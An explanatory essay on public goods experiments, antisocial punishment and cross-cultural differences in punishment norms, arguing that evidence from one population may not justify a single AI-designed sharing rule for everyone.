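# Punishment norms across cultures and the case against a single AI-designed institution

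## What is a public goods game, and what can it say about institutions?

A public goods game is an experiment in which each member of a small group either keeps some money or pays it into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among all the players, including those who paid nothing. Economists and psychologists use the game to study cooperation in situations where people can benefit from something without contributing to it. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, list voting, paying taxes, recycling and tackling climate change as everyday examples. Gächter (2014), in *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order*, treats social order as a public goods game because everyone gains when most people obey the law, but each person may gain a little more by breaking it.

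The game is useful for studying institutions because the experimenter sets the rules. Researchers can have the same people play under different rules to see how the rules change behavior, or have people in different countries play under the same rules to see how the players themselves differ. Researchers have done both. One team ran an identical game with students in sixteen cities. In 2022, a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an AI system design a rule for sharing out the fund, based on how people in the UK and USA played and voted.

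### The arithmetic

In the standard version four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens at the start of a round, their endowment. All four decide at the same moment how many tokens to contribute. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, the contributor included, so it is worth 1.6 tokens to the group and 0.4 to the person who gave it up. If a player contributes *g* tokens and the whole group contributes *G*, the player earns

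20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*

Contributing one more token raises both *g* and *G* by one, which changes the player's earnings by −1 + 0.4, a loss of 0.6 tokens. The loss is the same whatever the other three players do, so each player always earns more by keeping a token. Yet if all four keep everything, they finish with 20 tokens each, compared with 32 if they all contribute everything.

The cases in between show where the temptation lies. The table assumes that each player gives either all 20 tokens or none.

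| Players who contribute everything | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A free rider is a player who contributes little or nothing and still benefits from what others contribute. The lone free rider in the second row has the best result in the table, and the lone contributor in the fourth row has the worst. Researchers still use groups of four and multiply contributions by 1.6, as in *The determinants of trust*, a study with representative samples from six OECD countries.

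### Why contributions fall

Real players start with moderate contributions and then give less over time. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of twelve experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment. By the last round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. More rounds do not seem to help. Gächter describes an experiment in which groups that knew they would play fifty rounds cooperated no better, on average, than groups that played ten.

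One explanation for why contributions fall over repeated rounds is disappointment in what others give. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, asked 140 students in Zurich how much they would contribute if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20, with real money at stake. About 55 percent were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 23 percent gave nothing in every case, and the rest followed other patterns. The students also played ten ordinary rounds and reported how much they expected others in their group to give. Contributions fell mainly because people only partly matched what others gave, which can happen even without free riders. For example, if everyone expects the others to give 10 tokens but gives 9, everyone will expect a little less than 10 in the next round and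 give a little less than they expect.

The rival explanation is that players begin confused and slowly learn that they earn more by keeping the money. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* supports this explanation. Fischbacher and Gächter argue against it by citing a 1988 experiment in which James Andreoni restarted the game after contributions had fallen, and contributions recovered. If players had simply learned the selfish strategy, they should have kept using it. *The stability of conditional cooperation* notes that contributions decline over time but rarely vanish, which is also hard to explain if players are learning to keep the money.

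This disagreement matters to anyone who designs rules. If players are slow learners, a rule that makes contributing profitable should be enough once they understand it. If they are disappointed cooperators, they also need to be convinced that the others will contribute, which may depend a good deal on who the others are.

### Punishment by other players

Peer punishment adds a second stage to each round. After seeing what everyone contributed, each player may spend tokens to reduce any other player's earnings. In the version that Herrmann and colleagues used, each token spent removes three from the target, who never learns which player spent it.

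The lone free rider in the table ends up with 44 tokens, 12 more than the 32 that full contribution would have brought. Four tokens spent on punishment cancel that gain, and a fifth turns it into a loss. Spending five tokens costs each of the three contributors less than two, so punishment is cheap as a threat. Carrying it out is wasteful, because each token spent reduces the group's total by four, the punisher's one and the target's three. Five tokens of punishment therefore reduce the total by 20. If the free rider then starts contributing fully, the group gains 12 tokens in each later round, so it needs two such rounds to come out ahead.

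Standard economic theory predicted that allowing players to punish each other would make no difference. A selfish player has no reason to pay for punishment in the last round, or to punish a stranger they won't meet again, and if everybody knows this the threat is empty. Fehr and Gächter tested the prediction on 112 students in Zurich. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, the average contribution was 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. Among strangers reshuffled every round, it was 3.7 without and 11.5 with. Instead of the one-for-three rule, each punishment point cut the target's earnings by a tenth, and points cost more as a player assigned more of them to the same target. Fehr and Gächter did use one-for-three in a later experiment, where everyone had entirely new partners in each of six rounds. More than 80 percent of participants punished somebody at least once,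 according to Gächter. People with nothing to gain from punishing others had enforced cooperation without police or courts, and this looked like a general remedy.

The same data also gave reasons for caution. In the article they published under the same title, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tracked the players' earnings and found that punishment at first made the groups poorer. Groups that stayed together earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onward, while the reshuffled strangers did so only in the last two rounds. By the final round the gain was roughly 20 percent in the stable groups and 10 percent among the strangers.

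Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, question how well laboratory results apply elsewhere, because players can do little except punish. People outside the laboratory can withhold help from a cheat or walk away, and field studies suggest that they often prefer to. Raihani and Bshary also argue that many punishers care more about ending up ahead of the target than about reforming anyone. In Zurich, some students punished people who had contributed more than average, which is consistent with this argument. The possible reasons in a questionnaire afterwards ranged from error to revenge, and Fehr and Gächter discuss this punishment only in a footnote.

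### Terms for comparing societies and rules

Eight years later, Herrmann and colleagues named this behavior antisocial punishment, which they defined as peer punishment of someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. For example, Anna gives 10 tokens, Ben gives 18, and Anna spends one token to take three from Ben. The definition doesn't depend on motive. Anna may want revenge for an earlier round, dislike being shown up, or even hope to push Ben up to 20. It also depends on the punisher's own contribution rather than a general standard of generosity, so it includes a player who gave 2 tokens and punishes one who gave 3.

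A single act like Anna's may be a whim, whereas a punishment norm is a group's shared view of who may be punished, for what, how and by whom. Fehr and Gächter give an example from the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. This was a norm even though outsiders might think the strike-breakers had done nothing wrong. Theorists have argued that punishment can sustain almost any norm, good or bad. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports experimental support for the claim about bad norms, using a version of the game in which contributing was inefficient.

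A mechanism is a fixed rule that turns what people do into what each of them receives, such as the equal split in the standard game. Another mechanism would divide the fund in proportion to contributions, so that someone who put in 20 tokens got 32 back and someone who put in nothing got nothing. Each token contributed would then return 1.6 to the contributor, so players would earn more by contributing than by free riding. The drawback is that endowments may differ. A player who starts with 10 tokens and gives them all ends with 16, half of what a player who starts with 20 and gives them all receives. Under peer punishment, players decide whom to sanction, whereas under a sharing rule like this one, the consequences are fixed in advance. DeepMind's AI system designed a sharing rule.

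Choosing between mechanisms requires finding out what people want. Value elicitation is collecting people's judgements or choices to decide how an AI system should act, for instance by letting players try two sharing rules and vote for one. Aggregation is combining many people's judgements into one decision, rule or score, and the simplest example is counting those votes. Even a simple count can hide differences between groups. For example, two towns might have 100 voters each, with 90 in the first preferring an equal split and 70 in the second preferring payment in proportion to contributions. The equal split would win the combined vote by 120 to 80, although the second town rejected it by 70 to 30.

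### Working, being liked, and having the right

Suppose a town's water company starts charging double to any household that uses more than an equal share. Meter readings could show whether the rule works, once someone has decided what counts as working. That decision can change the answer. In Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, punishment succeeded from the start when measured by contributions, but only from the fourth round when measured by earnings.

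Whether people like the rule is a separate question, which a survey or a vote can answer. Households may prefer a flat fee that lets the reservoir run dry to a charge that keeps it full.

Legitimacy is the right to set rules for a group, as distinct from the good effects of those rules. Even if the charge saved water and pleased most of the town, a household could still ask who authorized the company to impose it and how anyone could contest it or get it changed. Popularity is relevant, since a rule that people chose for themselves has a better claim on them than one imposed from outside. But popularity alone cannot settle the question, because a majority can be content with a rule that falls on people who had no vote. Experiments cannot settle it either. The students in Zurich had agreed to follow the experimenters' rules for about two hours, for an average of 41 Swiss francs, so nobody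 needed to ask what right the experimenters had to impose them, whereas the people of a town have made no such agreement.

People easily confuse these questions, especially when an AI designed the rule, because the same data can seem to answer all of them. Evidence that players contributed more under a rule and voted for it comes from particular people, so it doesn't settle whether others should adopt it. The payoff formula is the same in Boston and Muscat, but a rule's results depend on how people respond to it, and their votes depend on what they think is fair. A rule fitted to one population may therefore not suit another.

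## How differently do people punish in different societies?

To test whether peer punishment works the same way everywhere, Herrmann and colleagues ran their game with 1,120 university students in sixteen cities, including Boston, Athens, Muscat, Minsk and Chengdu. The students in each city formed a participant pool, meaning the people researchers recruit in one place for an experiment rather than the whole society they live in.

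Each pool played the game with and without punishment. In the punishment condition, students could assign each other member of their group up to ten punishment points after every round, and each point cost the punisher one token. Groups stayed together for ten rounds in each condition, so each had time to settle at its own level of cooperation.

The students were similar in age, came from middle-class families and usually did not know each other, so differences in age or education cannot explain much of the variation between cities. But the results from Muscat come from some undergraduates there and may not hold for other Omanis.

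### Whom the students punished

Students in all sixteen cities paid to punish free riders, and the amounts differed little from city to city. In Boston, they spent an average of 0.96 tokens on a group member who had contributed up to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens on one who had contributed at least 11 tokens less. After Herrmann and colleagues adjusted for the students' backgrounds and the size of the shortfall, chance alone would produce differences between cities as large as those that remained about six times in a hundred.

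Antisocial punishment also appeared in every city, but the amount varied greatly. Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham had the least, and Muscat, Athens and Riyadh had the most. In some pools, students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had just as harshly as free riders. Some of this punishment was probably revenge, since students who lost tokens to punishment in one round tended to punish more antisocially in the next.

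Most earlier research on punishment had come from places where antisocial punishment is rare, which helps explain why researchers had paid it little attention.

### What the option to punish did to contributions

The table gives the average contribution in five of the sixteen cities, out of a possible 20 tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
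| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Without punishment, Melbourne had the lowest average contribution of all sixteen cities, and Minsk and Muscat both contributed more than Boston. With punishment, Boston contributed 90 percent of the endowment, the highest of any city, and Athens contributed 29 percent, the lowest. The gap between the top and bottom cities grew from 6.6 tokens to 12.3.

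The option to punish widened the differences between cities and changed their order from most to least cooperative. Across all sixteen, the rank correlation between the averages in the two conditions is only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship between the two orders. The first column of the table alone gives no reason to expect that punishment would help in Melbourne and fail in Muscat.

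Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower average contributions in the punishment condition, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 pools and made no significant difference in the other five. In comparable earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe, the option had always raised them.

The option to punish also did more harm than contributions alone show. Students in Muscat contributed about as much with it as without it, but they ended up poorer because they paid to punish others and lost tokens when others punished them.

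One likely reason for the failures is that free riders responded less to punishment in some cities than in others. In pools with more antisocial punishment, low contributors who lost tokens raised their contributions by less in the next round (a rank correlation of −0.87). A free rider who expects to lose tokens even after contributing more has little reason to change. Antisocial punishment was also linked to lower contributions among groups in the same city. When Herrmann and colleagues compared 273 groups and allowed for differences between pools, one extra point of average antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower over the last nine rounds, while an extra point of punishment for free riders was associated with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher.

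These are correlations, and part of the gap in contributions existed before anyone had been punished. Pools that later punished antisocially contributed less even in the first round of the punishment condition. Their members may have expected antisocial punishment, or they may have trusted each other less to begin with.

### Farmers, herders and foragers

Undergraduates are an unusual group in any country. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reported experiments with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, city workers in Accra, adults in Missouri and one group of American students. Participants played once, anonymously, for a day's local wage. Both main games measured whether people would pay to punish, though the experiments did not include a public goods game.

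In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who rejects a small offer gives up money to punish the proposer. The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker. Suppose the first player has $100 and gives $10 to a second player. The onlooker, who starts with $50, can spend $10 to take $30 from the first player.

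People in every population punished more often as offers became more unequal, but the rate varied greatly between populations. Overall, 56.5 percent of players in the ultimatum game rejected an offer of a tenth of the money. The share was below 15 percent in five populations, including the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Samburu, and above 60 percent in four others. When the first player in the onlooker game gave nothing, about 28 percent of Tsimane and Hadza onlookers punished, compared with more than 90 percent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

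Some people also rejected generous offers. In 6 of the 14 populations outside the university, players became more likely to reject an offer as it rose from half of the money towards all of it. In two populations, about half or more rejected an offer of the whole sum. Refusing a generous offer differs from fining a group member who contributed a lot, and it may have different motives. Still, these refusals mean that hostility to generous behavior is not confined to students or to ten-round games in which grudges can build up.

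Populations that punished more in the onlooker game also gave more in a third game, in which one player simply decided how much to hand over. Henrich and colleagues concluded that "the same institutional forms may function quite differently in different populations". Their games measured individual choices and never followed a group living under a rule, so they do not show this directly. The sixteen-city experiment followed groups, and its results supported the prediction.

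### How much depends on the game

*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) pooled 83 results from public goods games with 7,361 participants in 18 countries. Averaged across these results, punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely contributions vary.

That figure is probably too high. Experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published, and the pattern of results suggested that some were missing. When Balliet and Van Lange added 12 estimated results to account for them, the average fell to 0.57.

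The effect ranged from −0.16 in Greece and −0.15 in Saudi Arabia to 1.76 in the Netherlands and 2.14 in Australia. Much of this evidence comes from the sixteen-city experiment itself, so that part is not independent support for the experiment's findings. For 10 of the 18 countries, including Greece, Saudi Arabia and Australia, the only results come from Herrmann and colleagues. The analysis does not include Muscat, the city with the most antisocial punishment.

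The country averages also mix different versions of the game. Russia has an average effect of only 0.03, but six of its seven results come from games that people played just once. The repeated game in the Russian city of Samara gave an effect of 0.39. Punishment also had less effect in Switzerland when people played only once. Two one-shot games there gave effects of about 0.3, while the repeated games in Zurich and St. Gallen gave effects well above 1. Russia's effects are still lower than Switzerland's when the games match, but comparing the national averages exaggerates the gap.

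Results vary widely even within one country, with those from Britain ranging from −0.79 to 2.24. Punishment raised contributions more in countries where more people say they trust others, but trust alone accounted for 11 percent of the variation between results. Adding the number of rounds, group size and whether groups stayed together raised that figure to 38 percent.

A much larger experiment confirms how much the details matter. In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) varied 14 features of the game to create 360 versions, which 7,100 people played. Depending on the version, the option to punish raised players' welfare by as much as 43 percent or cut it by as much as 44 percent. An earlier version of the article, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*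 (2025), reports that the option to punish consistently raised contributions but often did not raise earnings. It also reports that the features interacted. For example, whether players could communicate affected how much more effective punishment became in longer games.

Participants in all sixteen cities played the same version of the game, so its design cannot explain why the results in Boston and Athens differed. But another version might have produced a wider or narrower gap, or put the cities in a different order.

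### India, Morocco and Turkey

Smaller studies of a few countries make it harder to rank whole societies by how much they punish. Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016), in *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, recruited 2,400 people online for a game in which one player could take 20 cents from another, who could then pay 10 cents to remove 30 cents from the first. Each pair played once, so nobody could be taking revenge for earlier punishment. Bone and colleagues varied the starting sums so that theft left some victims with less money than the thief and others with as much or more.

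In an experiment on theft, 962 potential victims in the United States and 176 in India decided whether to punish a partner. When the theft left the victim ahead of or level with the thief, 11 percent of Americans and 19 percent of Indians punished. When it left the victim behind, 27 percent of Americans and 50 percent of Indians did. The most striking difference was in how often they punished partners who had taken nothing. Americans hardly ever did, while Indians did so about as often as they punished a theft that had not left them behind. In an earlier version of the experiment, 3 percent of Americans and 16 percent of Indians punished a partner who had not stolen.

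Bone and colleagues also call this antisocial punishment, although there was no common fund and so no contributions to compare. They note that the Indian players punished more in every situation, so the punishment of innocent partners may reflect a general readiness to punish. The Indian sample was small, and people who do paid tasks online may differ from their neighbors in ways that vary between the two countries.

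In a more recent experiment, by contrast, Kamei, Sharma and Walker found less third-party punishment overall in India than in the UK. Their design also let third parties punish one another. In the UK, third parties punished those who let defectors off or punished antisocially, which pushed punishers towards targeting defectors. In India, letting third parties punish one another had no such effect. A single score for how punitive Indians are could not fit both experiments, since the earlier one measured how victims respond and this one measured how outsiders do.

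*The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021) presents the clearest challenge to the sixteen-city findings. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) It analyzes the choices of 360 students in the United States, the UK, Morocco and Turkey. The students played a public goods game once without punishment, then once with it, in new groups and without knowing the results of the first game. The basic payoffs matched those in the sixteen cities, but each token a student spent on punishment removed two from the target instead of three.

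With punishment available, average contributions rose from 7.9 to 10.4 tokens in the UK and from 7.1 to 8.1 in the United States. They did not change significantly in Morocco (4.6 without punishment, 5.4 with it) or Turkey (5.7 without, 5.5 with). Antisocial punishment cannot explain this difference, because it was slightly more common among the British and American students. Punishment of free riders was about the same in both pairs of countries.

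The students differed in their expectations. Those in the UK and the United States expected more cooperation from the other players, and they expected free riders to be punished more heavily than they actually were. A revised version of the paper, *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), also concludes that beliefs account for most of the gap in cooperation.

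The two studies may differ partly because feuds can develop over ten rounds in the same group but not in a game played once. Feuds cannot be the whole explanation, because earlier one-shot experiments, as Weber and colleagues note, found antisocial punishment in Russia and almost none in Switzerland. For now, there is stronger evidence that punishment helps less in some places than that antisocial punishment is always what stops it from helping.

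### Which sanctions people approve of

In nearly all of these games, the only way to punish people is to reduce their earnings. The games also record what people do rather than what they approve of. For *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues asked 22,863 people in 57 countries which responses to norm violations they approve of. They surveyed students and other adults who were easy to reach, so the samples do not represent whole populations.

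Respondents judged ten scenarios. In one, someone broke a rule about sharing a common resource. Others involved out-of-place behavior, such as listening to music through headphones at a funeral, or harsh reactions, such as answering an insult with violence. For each scenario, they rated how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark, gossip about the person, avoid them in future or do nothing.

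People in 26 countries rated the angry remark highest, and people in the other 31 rated doing nothing highest. Among the sanctions alone, 17 of those 31 countries rated gossip highest, and Thailand rated avoidance highest. On a scale from 0 to 5, the worldwide averages were 2.67 for doing nothing, 2.61 for the angry remark, 2.40 for gossip and 2.02 for avoidance. Most of the scenarios involved fairly minor offenses, which helps to explain why people rated doing nothing so highly.

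Countries couldn't be ranked from lenient to strict either. Those that approved more of physical confrontation tended to approve more of avoiding the offender and less of gossip (approval of physical confrontation and approval of gossip had a correlation of −0.72). A country where people enforce norms mainly by talking about offenders might therefore look lax in a game where fines are the only punishment.

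These opinions about imaginary cases seem to reflect stable differences between countries. A country's ratings were similar whether the offense concerned a shared resource or bad manners, and cities within a country differed much less than countries did. People also reported using a sanction more often in countries that approved of it, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60.

Eriksson and colleagues also found that in almost every country, the worse people considered an act, the more they approved of confronting the offender, gossiping about them or avoiding them, and the less they approved of doing nothing.

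### What people share

The tendency to punish wrongs done to others, called third-party punishment, seems to develop similarly in children across societies. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes an experiment with children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. Researchers found similarities in how this tendency develops and in how social norms influence it.

Ethnographies extend the evidence to societies that few experimenters have visited. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues examined thousands of ethnographic passages about 60 mostly nonindustrial societies. They counted as punishment any action that left someone worse off in response to a perceived offense, from ridicule to formal penalties. They estimated that third parties punished offenders in about 94 percent of the societies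 and that victims retaliated in about 67 percent.

Raihani and Bshary report that people in small-scale societies are usually less willing than Western students to pay to punish others in games, especially as third parties. This need not contradict Garfield and colleagues' finding, because the two measure different things. Garfield and colleagues needed only two confirmed passages to count a form of punishment as present in a society, which is little evidence of how often people there use it. They also counted penalties from a council or court, whereas a player in a game acts alone and pays personally. Raihani and Bshary also note that some communities focus on compensating the victim instead of penalizing the offender.

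In the ethnographic record, societies also differ in whom punishers defend. Ethnographers more often describe people punishing on behalf of their relatives where extended families organize much of social life, and on behalf of the whole community where there is more specialized work and more political integration.

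## Are the differences cultural, or do they come from something else?

Students in Athens and Boston behaved differently under the same rules, but this does not show that Greeks and Americans hold different norms about punishment. The students may have been angry, competitive or wary of strangers, or they may have expected different things from each other. The sixteen-city experiment recorded whom they punished but not why, so researchers have to infer their reasons from the pattern and from other experiments.

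### Why punish someone who gave more?

The obvious motive for antisocial punishment is revenge. Free riders lose tokens, suspect the generous players and punish them in return. Herrmann and colleagues based this explanation on all the pools combined, where losing tokens was linked to antisocial punishment in the next round. Suleiman and Samid (2021), in *Punishment Strategies across Societies*, looked at each city separately. They found a statistically significant link in Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen, where antisocial punishment was rare, but in only two of the eight pools with the most antisocial punishment, Samara and Seoul. A real effect can easily go undetected in a pool of about 50 students, so revenge may still have played a part in Athens or Muscat.

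Suleiman and Samid then ran their own test with 192 students in Haifa. Some stayed in the same group for six rounds, while others never met the same person twice. Both sets of students spent similar amounts on antisocial punishment, even though revenge should be less common among people who never meet again. Students who had just lost tokens also did not punish antisocially more than others. The comparison included only 18 fixed groups and five sessions of strangers, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

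By contrast, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, reshuffled the players in an online experiment every round and found that those who had been punished went on to punish more, both antisocially and otherwise. Most could not have punished the person who had punished them, so if this was revenge, they took it on the players they met next. Revenge also cannot explain all antisocial punishment. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus*, a review of research on antisocial punishment, note that a few students in the sixteen cities punished antisocially in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge.

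Another possible motive is resentment of people who make everyone else look stingy. Sylwester and colleagues describe an American experiment in which participants voted to expel members who gave a lot to the group and took little from it. Antisocial punishers in Haifa's fixed groups also spent more the further the target's contribution exceeded their own. But in most of the sixteen cities, antisocial punishment decreased as the target's contribution rose. If resentment were the motive, the most generous people should have been punished most. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some punishers wanted to push the target to give even more.

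Conformity would produce a different pattern again, because a conformist should punish anyone who stands out, whether for contributing more or less. Suleiman and Samid sorted the 1,120 students by whether the people they punished over the ten rounds had contributed more or less than they had themselves. The table gives the results for six cities.

| City | Punished nobody | Punished only lower contributors | Punished only equal or higher contributors | Punished both |
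|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 41% | 45% | 4% | 11% |
| Zurich | 17% | 49% | 7% | 27% |
| Seoul | 15% | 45% | 4% | 36% |
| Minsk | 24% | 28% | 7% | 41% |
| Athens | 11% | 23% | 11% | 55% |
| Muscat | 10% | 12% | 15% | 63% |

Students who punished only equal or higher contributors were a small minority everywhere. Most antisocial punishment came from people who also punished free riders. Suleiman and Samid call these people norm-keepers. They report that Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020) used the same data to sort players into norm-keepers and people who punish only free riders.

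The name implies a motive that the data cannot confirm. A student who punished at random would also appear in the last column, as would one who wanted to finish ahead of everyone else. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the target, so the punisher gains two tokens relative to the target, whoever the target is. Sylwester and colleagues found that more than half of the students in Muscat, Athens, Samara and Riyadh punished both ways, and they interpret this as competition for status.

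Experiments that change the price of punishment partly support the rivalry explanation. In a Swiss experiment that Sylwester and colleagues review, antisocial punishment disappeared when it cost the punisher as much as the target. In another experiment, players could express disapproval without affecting anyone's earnings. They expressed it toward low contributors but not generous ones, which fits a desire to reduce others' earnings better than a desire to enforce conformity. Rivalry over earnings doesn't explain everything, though. Among Dutch speakers, antisocial punishment made up 28 percent of all punishment at the usual price and still made up 13 percent when punishing cost three times as much as the damage it did, even though punishers then lost more than their targets.

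The last possible explanation is distrust of strangers. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries that score as collectivist, where people deal mainly with close-knit networks and may regard anonymous players as outsiders. Experiments on group membership give this explanation mixed support. Sylwester and colleagues report that players in Papua New Guinea punished fair behavior most when it came from someone in another group. In Japan, there was little antisocial punishment, and group membership made no difference to it. In the Swiss army, men from different platoons punished each other antisocially only when the experimenters made the platoons compete, so rivalry may matter more than whether people are strangers.

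Several of these motives probably operate at once, and only conformity involves anything like a norm. A cultural explanation has to show why the motives are stronger in some countries than in others.

### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues used two national indices to look for an explanation of the differences. They built the first, norms of civic cooperation, from the World Values Survey, in which representative samples of residents rate tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging from 1 (fully justified) to 10 (never justified). The countries in the experiment scored between 6.91 and 9.79, almost the full range among the 81 countries with data. The second index is the World Bank's rule of law indicator, which combines many measures of how far people trust and obey the rules, including the quality of the police, the courts and contract enforcement, and the likelihood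 of crime. On its scale of −2.5 to 2.5, the countries in the experiment scored between −1.23 and 1.96.

Herrmann and colleagues found less antisocial punishment where civic norms were stronger and where the rule of law was stronger, after controlling for each group member's contribution, the round and the students' backgrounds. Both links remained when one regression included both indices, although the coefficient for civic norms shrank by about a third. Students from countries with stronger civic norms also punished free riders more heavily, as one would expect if they had absorbed a norm against free riding. The rule of law had no significant link with the punishment of free riders.

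These results make it unlikely that the cities differed only because of which students happened to take part, but they are much weaker evidence about what caused the difference. The sixteen pools come from fifteen countries, because Zurich and St. Gallen are both Swiss. The regressions on antisocial punishment cover about 20,000 decisions, but every student in a country has the same score on each index, so there are at most fifteen values of each index to compare. Herrmann and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if each four-person group were independent. Groups in one country share much more than an index score, so the links between the indices and antisocial punishment are probably less certain than they look.

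Fifteen countries are also too few to separate causes that occur together. Sylwester and colleagues note that antisocial punishment was more common in countries that were poorer, less democratic and more hierarchical, and that national income is closely tied to the rule of law. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) found that the two indices are also related, with a correlation of 0.39 across 52 countries. Benedikt Herrmann, who co-wrote the original study and the later review, accepts in the review that the link between antisocial punishment and the rule of law is circular. Weak courts might lead people to settle scores themselves, or that habit might make courts harder to run.

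National averages may also be a poor guide to individuals. If weak civic norms cause antisocial punishment, civic-minded people within a country should do less of it. Sylwester and colleagues describe an experiment in rural and urban Russia in which university graduates and members of voluntary organizations punished antisocially more than others did. This is the opposite of what the national correlation would suggest, though the game was played only once and voluntary organizations in the former Soviet Union may not resemble those elsewhere.

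### Counting punishment differently

Some punishment that counts as antisocial looks reasonable from the group's point of view. Suppose four players contribute 2, 3, 15 and 20 tokens, and the player who gave 2 punishes the one who gave 3. This counts as antisocial because the target gave more than the punisher, but the target still gave far less than the group's average of 10. In *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, Fu and Putterman reanalyzed the sixteen-city data, calling punishment "perverse" if the target contributed at least the group average and "normal" if the target contributed less.

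The ranking of cities hardly changed. Pools with a larger share of antisocial punishment also had a larger share of perverse punishment (correlation of 0.93), so the original pattern does not depend on the definition.

The new categories are more useful for explaining how people reacted. In the eight pools with the least antisocial punishment, each token that others spent on punishing a below-average contributor raised that player's next contribution by about 0.9 tokens. In the other eight pools, the increase was about 0.4 tokens. Perverse punishment lowered the next contribution by about 0.3 tokens in both sets of pools.

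Low contributors may have responded less in the more antisocial pools because anonymous punishment was harder to interpret there. A student who thinks the fine came from a fellow free rider has less reason to feel ashamed. A low contributor who guessed that the punisher had given more would have been right about 90 percent of the time in the most cooperative pools and about 75 percent in the less cooperative ones.

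Students in different cities also faced different situations once play began. In the eight pools with more antisocial punishment, 11.8 percent of opportunities to punish involved a below-average contributor who had given at least as much as the potential punisher, compared with 5.8 percent in the other pools. Students in the more antisocial pools punished in 28.5 percent of these cases, compared with 16.5 percent elsewhere. Both the situations students faced and their readiness to punish therefore contributed to the gap in antisocial punishment.

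Suleiman and Samid question the usual view that punishment, when it works, does so by frightening free riders into contributing. In the sixteen-city data, most of the increase in contributions came from students who punished nobody or punished only free riders. These students raised their contributions more in the first round with punishment, before anyone had used it, than in all the later rounds together. Some of that jump may come from the fresh start, since contributions also recover when researchers restart the game without punishment. But the jump suggests many students were willing to give more as soon as they believed others would.

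Pools in which a larger share of punishers targeted only free riders also gained more from having the option to punish. This does not by itself show that such people make a pool cooperative, because how a punisher is classified depends partly on the group. The lowest contributor has nobody lower to punish, and the highest can punish antisocially only if someone else gave as much. The same student might have been classified differently in another group.

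### The same kind of people under different rules

A simpler alternative to the cultural explanation is that the rules of the game matter as much as the players. The large experiment by Alsobay and colleagues is the best evidence for this. Of its 7,100 participants, 6,496 were recruited through Prolific and lived in the United States, the UK or Canada. The other 604 came from a panel on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Punishment helped some groups a great deal and hurt others badly, even though the experiment did not deliberately vary culture between them.

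Alsobay and colleagues measured welfare on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. The largest gain in the first wave, 43 percent, is an average over a cluster of similar versions, each run only once. In a second wave, where most versions ran 8 to 12 times, the best result was a rise from 0.63 to 0.81, or 29 percent, and the worst was a fall from 0.72 to 0.40, or 44 percent. Even these extremes are probably exaggerated, because only about a third of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between versions and the rest was sampling error.

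The real differences were partly predictable. A statistical model trained on the first wave explained about half of the variation in how well groups did with punishment in the second wave. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions, and none were more accurate than the model.

Whether players could chat mattered most by far to the model's predictions. When the researchers scrambled that information, the model's error rose by 60 percent. The error rose by 18 percent when they scrambled whether the money started in the players' own accounts or in the common fund, and by 11.5 percent when they scrambled the length of the game. The effects of these features also depended on other features. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat. Starting the money in the common fund helped when players could withdraw any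 amount but did harm when they had to leave all of it or withdraw all of it. How much damage each token of punishment did, which researchers have studied a great deal, made almost no difference to the predictions.

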